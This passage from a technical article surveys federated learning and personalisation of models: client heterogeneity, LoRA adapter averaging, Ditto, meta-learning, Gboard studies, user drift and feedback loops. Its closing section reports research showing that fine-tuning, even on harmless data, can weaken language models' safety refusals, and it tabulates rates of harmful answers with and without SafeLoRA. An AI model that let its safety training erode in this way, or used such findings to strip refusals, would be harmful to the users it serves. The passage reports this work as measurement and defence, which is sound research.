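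| Light | Total number of examples |

Its most relevant comparison is between EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and FEMNIST, which groups such characters by writer. Both have about 800,000 images, but median accuracy across published studies was 88.8% on EMNIST and 80.9% on FEMNIST.

The ranking is a rough guide at best. The survey describes its analysis as varying one trait at a time, but its figures come from studies that used different models and training lengths and sometimes included deliberate attacks. On one dataset of house numbers, reported accuracy after 100 rounds ranged from 45% to 82%. Two of the three "strong" traits also make ordinary central training harder. For example, CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, many of them similar, so a lower score on it does not measure how much federation reduces accuracy.

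### Starting from a pretrained model

Many federated experiments start from random parameters, but a developer can often start from a model already trained on public data. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Where to Begin?*, compared the two starting points on a Dirichlet split of CIFAR-10 and on three naturally divided datasets: FEMNIST, Stack Overflow and Reddit comments. Pretraining greatly narrowed the accuracy gap between evenly mixed and heterogeneous data. On CIFAR-10, extra local training no longer reduced the final accuracy. The server's choice of optimiser, the rule for applying the averaged update, also mattered more than any method for handling heterogeneity.

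Clients that started from random parameters sent updates almost at right angles to one another, while clients that started from a pretrained model sent more similar updates. The pretrained models also had flatter error surfaces. Their largest curvature at the start of training was about 7 times smaller on CIFAR-10 and 14 times smaller on FEMNIST, but only 2 times smaller on Reddit and 1.2 times on Stack Overflow. In the two-client example, dividing both curvatures by ten moves the settling point after ten local steps from 0.60 to 0.73, just as the smaller step size did. Flatter surfaces may explain part of the improvement for images, but probably less of the improvement for text.

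Size seems to help as well. *FedYolo* (2023) found that larger pretrained models were more robust to differences between clients.

Pretraining doesn't remove the problem, though. *FedLWS* (2025) reports that federated averaging from a pretrained image network was less accurate when the data was split more unevenly. Moving from α = 1 to the more uneven α = 0.1 lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 86.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.8% to 64.0% on CIFAR-100. In the 2018 experiments, a network already trained centrally on CIFAR-10 lost accuracy when training continued with federated averaging on an extremely uneven split. A pretrained model also can't suggest "Anna" to one user and "Tom" to another unless something in its input identifies the user.

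### Averaging adapters from unlike clients

Averaging LoRA adapters creates another problem. Each adapter changes the model through the product of two matrices, B and A. If the server averages the B matrices and the A matrices separately, the product of those averages generally differs from the average of the products BA.

Suppose each matrix is a single number. One client has B = 1 and A = 1, and another has B = −1 and A = −1. The product BA is 1 for both, so their adapters are identical. But averaging B and A separately gives 0 for each, so the combined adapter does nothing. Clients that start each round from the same matrices will rarely end up this far apart, but the error grows as their matrices diverge.

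*RBLA+* (2026) lists several remedies. FFA-LoRA, for example, keeps A fixed for every client and trains only B, which makes the average exact. The server can also multiply each client's matrices together before averaging, though the result has a higher rank.

Even an exact average can cause trouble, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dysco*, explain. Suppose the server adds two clients' adapters to a layer W. For an input h₁ from client 1, the layer computes

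(W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)h₁ = (W + B₁A₁)h₁ + B₂A₂h₁

The last term is client 2's adapter acting on client 1's data. Federated training is meant to let clients learn from each other, so this term may help if their tasks are related, but it interferes if their tasks conflict.

Dysco is designed to prevent interference by choosing each client's A so that it barely responds to the other clients' inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning a language model with a billion parameters on hospital notes. Each of four clients had to detect a different condition, such as liver disease or weight loss, so the correct answer for the same note could be yes for one client and no for another.

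| Method | Average accuracy | With Dysco |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federated averaging | 80.8% | 82.5% |
| Federated averaging with server momentum | 79.9% | 84.2% |
| FedProx | 78.3% | 81.9% |
| SCAFFOLD | 49.5% | 50.0% |

FFA-LoRA scored 78.3%, below plain averaging, so making the average exact did not make up for training only one matrix.

SCAFFOLD did no better than guessing in the hospital test. *RegionFed* (2026) also reports that SCAFFOLD fell below 10% accuracy on a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, although it reached 79.5% with a small image network on naturally divided handwriting data. The hospital result may be due to the optimiser, AdamW, which rescales the step for every parameter, while SCAFFOLD's correction assumes plain gradient steps. SCAFFOLD's success on simple models is a poor guide to its performance on language models.

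Dysco works better for a few institutions than for many phones, because it runs out of separate directions as clients are added. In a simulation, a model of width 128 with rank-4 adapters had room for 32 clients. Dysco reduced the final training error from 0.36 to 0.05 with four clients, but only from 0.55 to 0.30 with 100. A model of width 4,096 with rank-8 adapters would have room for 512 clients, far fewer than the thousands of phones in a typical Gboard round.

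Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, found that LoRA can do substantially worse than training the full model when clients' data differ. They attribute this to two mismatches. First, each client searches only a restricted set of changes, while the server combines the results in the full space of parameters. Second, clients' optimisers maintain running statistics that the server doesn't synchronise, which increases drift from round to round.

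Some clients may do better if their adapters aren't pooled. *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (2026) derives when pooling beats training alone, which depends on whether the gain from what clients have in common outweighs the loss from combining them. The paper also gives a method for detecting clients whose adapters don't fit the common pattern. In a controlled test where models learned to copy sequences, the method detected such a client and gave the others better accuracy than training alone or plain averaging.

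## Methods of personalisation and which users gain

Most clients do best somewhere between pooling their models completely and training alone, because each user has little data of their own, and the plentiful data from other users describes different people.

### The best blend of personal and shared data

Suppose an app estimates how many stars a user typically gives to films. Users' true averages have a variance of 0.25 around the population average, and each user's ratings have a variance of 1 around that user's true average. The app has enough users to estimate the population average almost exactly, but only four ratings from this user.

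The average of the four ratings has an expected squared error of 1/4, or 0.25. The population average has the same expected error, because that is how much users differ from it. An equal blend halves the error:

0.5² × 0.25 + 0.5² × 0.25 = 0.125

In general, if the app has n ratings, the noise variance is σ², the variance between users is τ² and the weight on the user's own average is w, the expected error is

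w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ²

which is lowest when

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

| Ratings | Error of own average | Error of population average | Best weight on own average | Error of best blend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.042 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.0096 |

A user with 100 ratings gains almost nothing by borrowing.

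The blend that works best on average is not the best for every user. Suppose users' true averages follow a bell curve and the app has four ratings from each user. About 44% of users are within 0.29 stars of the population average, and for them the population average alone would have a lower expected error than the equal blend. Another 8% are more than 0.87 stars away and would do better with only their own ratings. Four ratings are too few to tell reliably which users belong to either group.

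### What each method keeps personal

Personalising a model with millions of parameters involves the same choice. The shared model corresponds to the population average, and a model trained from scratch on one user's data corresponds to that user's average.

The simplest method is **local fine-tuning**, in which each client further trains its own copy of the shared model. Any parameter can change, but the amount of training limits how far. In the ratings example, suppose the estimate starts at the population average and each step moves it a tenth of the remaining distance to the user's own average. After seven steps, the weight on the user's data is 1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52, which is about right for a user with four ratings. After 31 steps it is 0.96, which is about right for a user with 100.

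**Personal layers** can sit near a model's input or its output. *An Empirical Study of Personalized Federated Learning* (Matsuda, Sasaki and colleagues, 2022) describes both arrangements. FedPer and FedRep share the layers near the input and keep those near the output personal, while LG-FedAvg does the reverse. Personal output layers should suit people who want different answers to the same input, for example when one person wants "Anna" suggested after "love from" and another wants "Tom". Personal input layers should suit people whose handwriting differs but who agree on what each letter is.

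**Stored examples** can replace personal parameters. The kNN-Per method finds the user's ten past examples most similar to the current input and blends their answers with the shared model's prediction. The weight on the stored examples runs from 0 to 1, like w in the ratings example.

**Clusters** of similar users share a model. In HypCluster and IFCA, the server sends out several models, and each client picks the one that makes the fewest errors on its data and helps train it. Only the choice of model is personal, so a user needs little data, but every client must download all the models. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Motley*, found that clients often all chose the same model, especially when there were more than two. On text from TED talks, though, two clusters separated English from Spanish speakers.

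**One adapter per user** means training a LoRA adapter on each person's history. The user borrows everything in the frozen model.

#### Ditto's penalty

Ditto, a method from Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, trains a full personal model for each client but penalises its distance from the shared model. If F_k(v) is the error of a model v on client k's data and x* is the best shared model, client k's personal model minimises

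F_k(v) + (λ/2)‖v − x*‖²

With λ = 0, the client trains alone. As λ grows, the personal model approaches the shared one. In the ratings example, if F_k is half the squared distance from the user's own average, Ditto gives that average a weight of 1/(1 + λ). The best λ is therefore 1 for a user with four ratings and 0.04 for a user with 100. FedProx has a similar penalty but still ends with one model for everyone.

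In each round, a client trains a copy of the shared model and sends back the update. It then trains its personal model for a few steps and must keep that model for the next round, just as SCAFFOLD clients must keep their estimates. A client can also wait until the shared model is finished and then fine-tune it with the penalty. Li and colleagues found that training the two models together could give better results, particularly when malicious clients had corrupted the shared model.

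#### Training a better starting point

Meta-learning changes the goal of shared training. The server no longer looks for the model that works best as it is, but for the one that works best after each user has fine-tuned it. Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning*, proposed a federated version called Per-FedAvg. If U_i(x) is the model that client i reaches by fine-tuning x, and f_i is that client's error, the server chooses x to minimise

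(1/N) Σ f_i(U_i(x))

over N clients. For a single step of size β, U_i(x) = x − β∇f_i(x).

The best starting point for personalisation can be far from the best shared model. In the two-client example of client drift, the best shared model is at 0.75, but if both clients will take ten steps of their own, the best starting point is about 0.02. Client 2's error is steeper, so it can cover nearly the whole distance to its optimum at 1 by itself. Client 1 moves too slowly to do the same, so the starting point needs to be close to its optimum at 0.

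| Starting point | Average error before fine-tuning | Average error after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.017 |
| 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.0006 |

A starting point that is excellent for users who fine-tune can therefore be very bad for a new user who has no data yet.

Federated averaging already does some meta-learning, as Jiang, Konečný and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Improving Federated Learning Personalization via Model Agnostic Meta Learning*. A client's update is the sum of the gradients from its local steps. The first gradient improves the shared model itself. The second approximately improves the model a user would have after one step of fine-tuning, the third after two steps, and so on. The extra local steps that cause client drift can therefore make the model easier to personalise.

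Jiang and colleagues trained models on handwritten characters from 2,500 writers and personalised them for 900 others. With five clients per round and two passes over their data, the shared model averaged 74.7% accuracy, which personalisation raised to 82.9%. With 20 passes, the shared model averaged 74.3%, but the personal models reached 87.8%. The extra passes gave no advantage with 20 clients per round, when both settings reached about 89.5%. So two shared models with similar accuracy can differ in how well they personalise, but more local training doesn't always help.

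### Gains on Gboard

The largest test of personalisation on real phones is still a Google study of Gboard, *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (Wang, Mathews and colleagues, 2019). The shared next-word model had 1.4 million parameters and was trained on 1.5 million phones. Each phone split its stored text by time, fine-tuned the model on the older 80% and tested it on the newest 20%. It then sent Google the model's accuracy before and after fine-tuning. The phones didn't use the personal models to make suggestions, so the study measured prediction accuracy rather than people's experience of typing.

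With the best settings, average accuracy rose from 16.6% to 19.0%, and 47% of users gained at least two percentage points. The paper gives the number of phones as more than 300,000 in one place and more than 500,000 in another. Some users lost accuracy, but the paper shows them only in histograms and gives no figure for their share.

Results depended heavily on the settings, and the worst ones lowered average accuracy by 1.9 points. In one comparison, a larger step size gave a smaller average gain (1.5 points instead of 1.8), but 39% of users gained at least two points, compared with 29% with the smaller step. More users also did badly with the larger step, so neither setting was better for everyone. Users with more text generally gained more, as the blending formula predicts.

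### Users who do better alone

A user might not need the shared model. Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this in *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation* (2020), using posts from 80,000 Reddit users who had each written 150 to 500 posts in a month. For each user, they trained a next-word model from scratch on the earliest 90% of that user's posts and compared it with the shared model on the rest.

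They also tried three ways of combining updates on the server: ordinary averaging, clipping with added noise for privacy, and taking the median, which limits the influence of malicious clients. The table shows the share of users whose own model, trained from scratch, was more accurate.

| How the server combined updates | Own model beat the shared model | Own model beat the adapted shared model |
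| --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging | 9.2% | 0.04% |
| Clipping and noise | 21.2% | 1.9% |
| Median | 52.2% | 18.7% |

With ordinary averaging, 7,377 people had no reason to use the unadapted shared model, but after adaptation only 28 were better off training a model alone. Adaptation raised average accuracy by 2.3 points with ordinary averaging, and by 2.1 points both with clipping and noise and with the median. The 2.1-point gain more than made up for the 1.4 points lost to clipping and noise, but not for the 2.8 points lost by taking the median.

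Many of the users who did better with a model trained only on their own data used few different words but used them unusually. One kept repeating "gucci gang". A model trained on such posts learns the pattern easily, but the pattern is lost when that model is averaged with others. When Yu and colleagues removed all 7,377 users who did better alone and retrained the shared model, average accuracy barely changed, from 20.02% to 20.01%, so these users' data had done little for anyone else.

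The results after adaptation are probably too favourable. Yu and colleagues tried four techniques: fine-tuning the whole model, fine-tuning only the top layers, penalising changes to important parameters, and training the personal model to imitate the shared one. They appear to have credited each user with whichever technique worked best, but a real phone would have to choose one before seeing the test posts. The last column also counts only users who would have been better off training alone. For some other users, the adapted model may have beaten the one they trained alone but still been less accurate than the shared model before adaptation.

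### Whether complex methods beat fine-tuning

Three groups published benchmarks of personalised federated learning in June 2022. Wu and colleagues reported how many users lost accuracy through fine-tuning:

| Data | Users in the dataset | Average before | Average after | Users who lost accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten characters | 3,400 | 84.4% | 90.3% | 5.2% |
| Photos of landmarks | 1,262 | 56.4% | 77.3% | 5.6% |
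| Stack Overflow posts | 380,000 | 26.9% | 28.2% | 14% |
| TED talks in two languages | 4,184 | 16.0% | 16.2% | 40% |

Personalisation also narrowed the gap in accuracy between users for handwriting and landmarks. The standard deviation fell from 10 to 6 points for handwriting and from 16 to 11 for landmarks, but the standard deviation didn't change on the text datasets.

The 40% figure for TED talks is hard to interpret because, even if fine-tuning had no real effect, chance alone would make nearly half the users look worse off on a small test set. Wu and colleagues confirmed that small test sets made the results noisier. They also found that users with few examples for fine-tuning were more likely to end up worse off, and that settings chosen for everyone suited some users badly. Some other settings had lower average accuracy than the best ones but left fewer users worse off.

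Fine-tuning had a higher average than clusters and stored examples on three of these four datasets. On TED talks, all three methods were within 0.1 points of one another. Stored examples hurt 20% of users on handwriting and 24% on Stack Overflow, more than fine-tuning did on either dataset.

Matsuda and colleagues provide the best evidence for plain fine-tuning. They compared 14 methods and variants on five datasets, usually with 20 clients. Federated averaging followed by fine-tuning had an average rank of 3.6, where 1 is best. Only FedMe, in which clients train their models to imitate one another, ranked higher, at 2.8, and it also needed fine-tuning. Ditto averaged 3.8, FedPer 8.0, FedRep 8.8 and LG-FedAvg 13.0. All clients joined every round, which should have favoured methods that keep personal parameters from one round to the next.

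But on lines from Shakespeare's plays in the same study, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 44.9% to 42.5%, while Ditto reached 49.3%. Ditto's penalty may have kept it from fitting a character's few lines too closely.

*pFL-Bench* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) also supports complex methods, though none of the more than 20 variants it tested was best overall. On handwriting from 200 writers, Ditto was more accurate than fine-tuning on average and helped the worst-served writers much more. On film-review sentences divided unevenly among 50 clients, it was far less accurate than fine-tuning.

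| | Shared model | Fine-tuning | Ditto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Handwriting** | | | |
| Average accuracy | 84.0% | 86.4% | 88.4% |
| Worst-served clients | 69.1% | 72.3% | 78.2% |
| Clients absent from training | 82.0% | 84.9% | 2.2% |
| **Film reviews** | | | |
| Average accuracy | 74.9% | 74.1% | 52.0% |
| Worst-served clients | 44.9% | 31.1% | 0% |

The 2.2% for new writers is little better than guessing among 62 characters. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Ditto, because the published method didn't specify how to handle new users and Chen and colleagues ran it unchanged. Starting new users from the shared model would be an obvious remedy. The film-review results are a more serious problem for Ditto, and also for fine-tuning, which barely changed the average but lowered the scores of the worst-served clients by almost 14 points.

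Institutions with plenty of data may need neither Ditto nor fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues' tests included 23 sensors that classified passing vehicles, each with about 1,900 examples. The shared model was 88.6% accurate. Training a separate model on each sensor's own data gave 93.7%, Ditto 93.8% and fine-tuning 93.9%.

These benchmarks don't show that complex methods generally beat fine-tuning. One such method, Ditto, sometimes does, especially for badly served users, but it can also fail completely. A developer who reports a gain from a complex method should compare that method with carefully tuned fine-tuning on the same users.

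### Replacing a private adapter with eight numbers

Newer work on language models gives a better argument for complexity. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, asked how much of a personal adapter is really personal. A private adapter in their tests had 4.19 million parameters. They replaced it with a code of eight numbers and a large set of shared parts, in a system called LINEUP:

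1. The developer trains 32 small adapters on data from many users.
2. A summary of a new user's history selects 4 or 16 of them, depending on the task.
3. For each request, the system mixes four of these, with weights that depend on the history and the request.
4. The eight-number code then adjusts the model's internal calculations. The system guesses the code from the user's history and refines it in ten training steps, changing nothing else.

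The system was better than private adapters on all six main tasks. Four of them are shown here, with Llama 2 7B as the base model:

| Task | Test users | Test questions | No personalisation | Private adapter | Eight-number code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tagging films, accuracy | 100 | 3,302 | 47.0% | 61.9% | 64.5% |
| Sorting news, accuracy | 49 | 6,033 | 78.3% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| Predicting product ratings, average error | 101 | 112 | 0.221 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
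| Writing paper titles, word overlap | 101 | 107 | 0.477 | 0.535 | 0.564 |

These figures are averages, and the paper's margins of error describe differences between three training runs, not between users. The paper doesn't report what share of users lost accuracy. For ratings and titles, that share wouldn't be meaningful, because most users had only one test question.

The eight-number code adds less accuracy than the headline result suggests. On film tagging, the shared adapters alone reached 63.4% accuracy. Adding the guessed code raised this to 63.9%, and refining the code raised it to 64.5%. Most of the personalisation came from using the user's history to choose among the shared adapters. When the system chose candidate adapters at random, accuracy fell to 49.7%. The system therefore needs the history, or a summary of it, as well as the code.

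Sui and colleagues also examined private adapters directly. A set of 32 directions learned from other users' adapters, fewer than 1% of those available, captured 54% to 68% of the changes in a new user's adapter. Much of what the adapters share is knowledge of the task rather than similar preferences. When the researchers shuffled the training examples among made-up users, directions learned from the resulting adapters still captured 38% to 54%. A developer can store this task knowledge once for everyone.

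A private adapter takes 8.4 MB per user, while a code takes 16 bytes per user plus 151 MB of parameters shared by all users. For 1,024 users, private adapters take 8.6 GB in total, compared with 151 MB for the codes and shared parameters.

Borrowing more also helps users with short histories. With a single past article, the eight-number system sorted news with 80.6% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for a private adapter and 78.3% without personalisation. Adding the past article to the prompt lowered accuracy to 75.0%, and PerFit, which learns a personal shift in the model's internal calculations, lowered it to 67.9%. With 32 articles, PerFit reached only 72.4%.

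The paper's theory gives a condition for when individual fitting is worthwhile. In a simplified model, refining one part of the code reduces the expected error if

(q + 2ρ)D > σ²/n

Here D is the average squared distance between users' best values and the system's first guesses, σ²/n is the noise from having only n examples, q measures how steeply the error rises, and ρ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the guess. With q = 1 and no penalty, the condition is D > σ²/n, which in the ratings example is when a user's own average beats the population average. A penalty makes the condition easier to meet because it limits how far noise can move the code.

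LINEUP's results are good evidence that a well-designed shared part can beat fine-tuning a private adapter. They don't yet show that a federated system could achieve this, because the paper describes no federated training of the shared parts.

### Keeping the shared model when it is better

Wang et al. and Wu et al. both suggest that a phone should first test its personal model on some of the user's text that the model hasn't trained on, and keep the shared model unless the personal one does better. This would protect many of the users who would otherwise lose accuracy, including some of the typical users in the ratings example for whom the population average was best.

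The test is less reliable when there is less text. An accuracy of 17% measured on 500 words has a standard error of about 1.7 points, not much less than Gboard's average gain of 2.4 points. Testing both models on the same words reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. The phone can be set to switch only if the improvement is larger, but then more users miss out on a personal model that would have helped them.

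## How a personal model changes as its user changes

A phone can test a new personal model on its user's recent text and keep the shared model if the shared model predicts better, but the result goes out of date if the user's habits change or further training changes the model.

### One user and three kinds of drift

Researchers use "drift" for three different things. Client drift happens within a round of federated training and can move the shared model away from its optimum. User drift is a change over time in a person's data, habits or preferences. Behavioural drift is a change over time in how a personal model acts, including loss of general skills or safety training.

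Suppose Ana is a nurse in Lisbon whose phone has a personal model for writing messages and also helps train the shared model. She moves to Berlin, takes a job with an insurance company and starts writing mostly in German.

Client drift would have occurred even if the user had stayed in Lisbon, because her phone's copy of the shared model shifts towards her own messages in every training round. Her relocation causes user drift, in which her old personal model predicts her new messages badly even though the model hasn't changed. Behavioural drift may follow when the phone retrains that model. The model gets better at German insurance letters, but it might also start making mistakes in Portuguese or answer a dangerous request that it used to refuse.

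A tester can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time:

| | What stays the same | What the tester changes | Sign of drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Client drift | Ana's data and the starting model | Number of local training steps | Her copy ends up further from the starting model |
| User drift | The model | Dates of the test messages | Accuracy is lower on newer messages |
| Behavioural drift | The test questions | Version of the personal model | The answers change |

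If the model's accuracy on Ana's messages from last month is poor, Ana may have changed or retraining may have damaged the model. A tester can help determine which by running an older saved copy on the same messages. If the older copy does better, retraining caused the problem. For an assistant with a memory store, the tester can ask the same questions with and without the stored memories.

### How fast a model should learn

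Suppose Ana's preferred length of reply is a number that takes a small random step before each conversation. Mathematicians call this a random walk. The steps have variance q = 0.01. The model never sees the number itself, only an observation y with noise of variance r = 1. It keeps a running average m and updates it after each observation:

m ← m + a(y − m)

Here a is the weight on the new observation. Each update multiplies the old error, including the latest step, by 1 − a and adds a times the noise. The error variance P therefore settles where

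P = (1 − a)²(P + q) + a²r

which gives

P = [(1 − a)²q + a²r] / [a(2 − a)]

The part with q comes from lagging behind Ana, and the part with r comes from following noise.

| Weight on each new observation | Error from lag | Error from noise | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The best weight here is about 0.095, but it depends on how fast the user changes. This table gives the total error for three users:

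| Weight | Steady user, q = 0.0001 | Ana, q = 0.01 | Restless user, q = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 24.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.095 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Each of the three weights works best for a different user. The weight that suits the steady user works very badly for the restless one, whose model would do much better using only the latest observation, which gives an error of 1.

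Even for one person, a fixed rate doesn't always work. After a sudden change, a weight of 0.1 halves the gap in about 7 observations, while a weight of 0.01 takes 69. Ana's model should learn slowly during her settled years in Lisbon and quickly after she moves. A system can raise the weight when its predictions keep missing in the same direction, but it needs several observations to tell a move from a holiday. Some facts, such as her sister's name, shouldn't change at all.

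### Forgetting old skills and overfitting to new text

In a neural network, the same parameters are used for many tasks, so learning one task can worsen performance on another. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. A Portuguese example has inputs (1, 0) and a correct output of 2. A German example has inputs (1, 1) and a correct output of 4. The weights start at (2, 0), which is right for Portuguese. Training on German alone raises both weights equally, to (3, 1). The German output is now correct, but the Portuguese output has risen to 3. Weights of (2, 2) would get both right, and training on both examples would lead to them. Researchers call mixing old examples into new training "replay".

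*ReasonCACHE* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the language model Llama 2 7B on mathematics problems substantially lowered its scores on three tests of general knowledge and common sense. An adapter doesn't change the base model's parameters, so removing it restores the original model exactly. But Ana would then lose her personalisation, unless the phone could switch the adapter off only for requests that don't need it.

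Researchers disagree about how much a model forgets while a LoRA adapter is switched on. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) cites studies that found LoRA strongly resistant to forgetting, while *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) cites others that observed forgetting with LoRA as well. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings, citing evidence that low-rank updates disturb a model less than full fine-tuning, but that the model also learns less from them. One person's messages are a narrow collection of text, and the same paper describes continued training on such text without replay as an established cause of weaker general skills, including following instructions.

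*User as Engram* (2026) reports that personal adapters recall a user's facts almost perfectly but are unreliable on questions that require reasoning from those facts. An adapter might recall that Ana is allergic to nuts and still suggest marzipan. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) found that giving each user a separate adapter protects the base model but leads to confident, made-up answers about things the user never mentioned.

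A model that learns too fast overfits to recent text, which is the same error the high weight causes in the tracking example. If Ana spends a week planning a friend's wedding, the model will suggest "flowers" when she writes to her insurance colleagues.

### SPRInG and selective updating

Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, tried to make a personal adapter follow lasting changes and ignore passing ones. The system updates the adapter once per period:

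1. It scores each new piece of the user's text and trains the adapter on the top 30%.
2. It scores those pieces again, together with older saved ones, and keeps up to 50 that the adapter has still not learned well.
3. When writing, it looks up at most two relevant saved pieces. If they match the request closely enough, it averages the next-word probabilities it gets with and without them.

The score is

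(log p_base − log p_adapter) + α log p_base

where the logs are average log-probabilities per token under the base model and under the model with the user's current adapter. The bracket is high for text the adapter hasn't learned, and the last term penalises gibberish. Kim and Kim set α to 1. Suppose an insurance email in German has a log-probability of −2.0 under the base model and −2.2 with Ana's old adapter. It scores 0.2 − 2.0 = −1.8. A Portuguese message to her sister, at −2.0 and −1.5, scores −2.5. A string of typing errors, at −6.0 and −6.5, scores −5.5. The system would choose the email first.

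The test used paper abstracts by 100 researchers and product reviews by 100 Amazon customers. Each person had written hundreds of pieces, which were sorted by date into five periods. Their writing changed over time: by one measure of meaning, the distance between a researcher's first and last periods was 7.1 times the distance between random samples of that researcher's work. For reviews, the ratio was 4.1. Kim and Kim caution that not every such difference is a change of preference, since a customer who buys a tent instead of a novel will write different words.

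The base model was Gemma 3 4B, and the scores are ROUGE-1, the word-overlap measure, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Abstracts, period 1 | Abstracts, period 4 | Reviews, period 1 | Reviews, period 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No personalisation | 0.302 | 0.298 | 0.301 | 0.303 |
| Adapter trained on the current period | 0.321 | 0.318 | 0.304 | 0.307 |
| Adapter trained on all text so far | 0.319 | 0.282 | 0.310 | 0.306 |
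| CAMA, an earlier method with replay | 0.336 | 0.337 | 0.305 | 0.314 |
| SPRInG | 0.346 | 0.351 | 0.325 | 0.324 |

On abstracts, the adapter trained on all text so far ended up worse than no personalisation, so replaying everything does not solve the problem. SPRInG continued to score highest. Its adapter alone raised the average score on abstracts from 0.301 to 0.324, and looking up saved text raised it to 0.351, so more than half of the gain came from the saved text.

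It is less clear that the system detects real changes in the user. For abstracts, training on the top-scoring 30% of the text gave 0.324, compared with 0.312 for a random 30% and 0.300 for all of it. But ranking the text only by its probability under the base model gave 0.323, almost the same as ranking by the full score, so the benefit may come mostly from choosing well-formed text. For reviews, all these choices gave between 0.309 and 0.313.

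Small trials with 10 users per group also suggest that no single setting suits everyone. Results were best for researchers with shorter histories when the adapter trained on half of their new text, and for those with long histories when it trained on a tenth.

Kim and Kim also simulated a sudden change like Ana's by replacing two periods of a researcher's data with someone else's and then switching back. In this test on 20 users, scores never fell more than 0.007 below those for the original data. Ana's change of language would be harder to handle, because both people in each swap were writing paper abstracts.

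A test for memorisation compared word-overlap scores on text the adapter had trained on with scores on text it had not, again for 20 users. With the adapter alone, both averages were 0.261. With saved text as well, they were 0.354 for the training text and 0.351 for the other text. This is evidence against wholesale memorisation, but it is little evidence about single details, because an adapter could reproduce one phone number without visibly changing the average.

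SPRInG takes about 1.6 times as long to produce each token as the base model. A faster version takes 1.11 to 1.15 times as long, but in the timing test its score fell from 0.336 to 0.327 on abstracts and from 0.331 to 0.319 on reviews.

### Learning from its own suggestions

A personal model influences the text it later trains on, because users accept some of its suggestions. Suppose Ana wants to end 60% of her emails with "Best wishes" and 40% with "Kind regards". Her phone always suggests the ending that is more common in its records, which is "Best wishes". When she would have written "Kind regards", she accepts the suggestion 30% of the time. Her emails then end with "Best wishes" 72% of the time (60% + 0.3 × 40%).

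The loop matters more once her preference changes. If she now wants "Best wishes" only 40% of the time, her emails still contain it 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 58% of the time, so the phone keeps suggesting an ending she no longer prefers. It will switch only when she wants "Best wishes" less than about 29% of the time.

Ignoring accepted suggestions would overcorrect, because when Ana wants "Best wishes" she has no reason to turn down the suggestion and type it by hand. A better remedy is to show no suggestion in a random 5% of emails and learn her preference from those. This gives unbiased data but takes 20 times as many emails to collect the same number of examples.

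Nobody seems to have measured this loop directly in personal language models. The nearest experiment is in *COPE* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which gave each of 256 simulated users a small set of trainable numbers that the model reads before each request. The users rated only some replies. For the rest, the model predicted the rating and trained on its own prediction.

The average score on new tasks rose from 2.36 to 4.58 out of 10 with real ratings for only a quarter of the replies, and to 4.74 with ratings for three quarters. Cao and colleagues also report that the model largely kept its general abilities. Learning from its own guesses therefore did not make the model worse, but it had three safeguards: real ratings corrected its guesses, a separate model checked that replies were complete, and a penalty kept it close to the original. The trial also lasted only 51 interactions per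 user, and the simulated users had fixed tastes, whereas a real user's opinions may shift in response to the model. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) raises the concern that user and model could pull each other into an echo chamber.

### How fine-tuning can weaken safety training

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and later fine-tuning can undo some of that training. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (Oh and Bui, 2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples could compromise a model's safety training. Harmless examples could weaken it too. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several proposed reasons. For instance, safety training may mainly affect the first few words of a reply, or it may depend on a small share of the model's parameters. In the first case,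 fine-tuning that changes how replies begin could remove refusals by accident.

More recent results are mixed. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained LoRA adapters for four small language models on harmless data and then asked 1,840 unsafe questions. They also tested a remedy called SafeLoRA, which compares versions of the model from before and after safety training. Where an adapter's changes point too far away from the difference between them, SafeLoRA keeps only the part that lies along it. The table shows some of the results, using the most accurate version of each adapter:

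| Model and training data | Harmful answers before | After LoRA | After SafeLoRA | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, SafeLoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.2% | 68.5% | 67.8% |
| Llama 8B, science | 5.1% | 3.6% | 6.7% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| Llama 1B, yes/no questions | 9.4% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 87.3% | 86.6% |
| Qwen 4B, mathematics | 27.0% | 8.5% | 6.9% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
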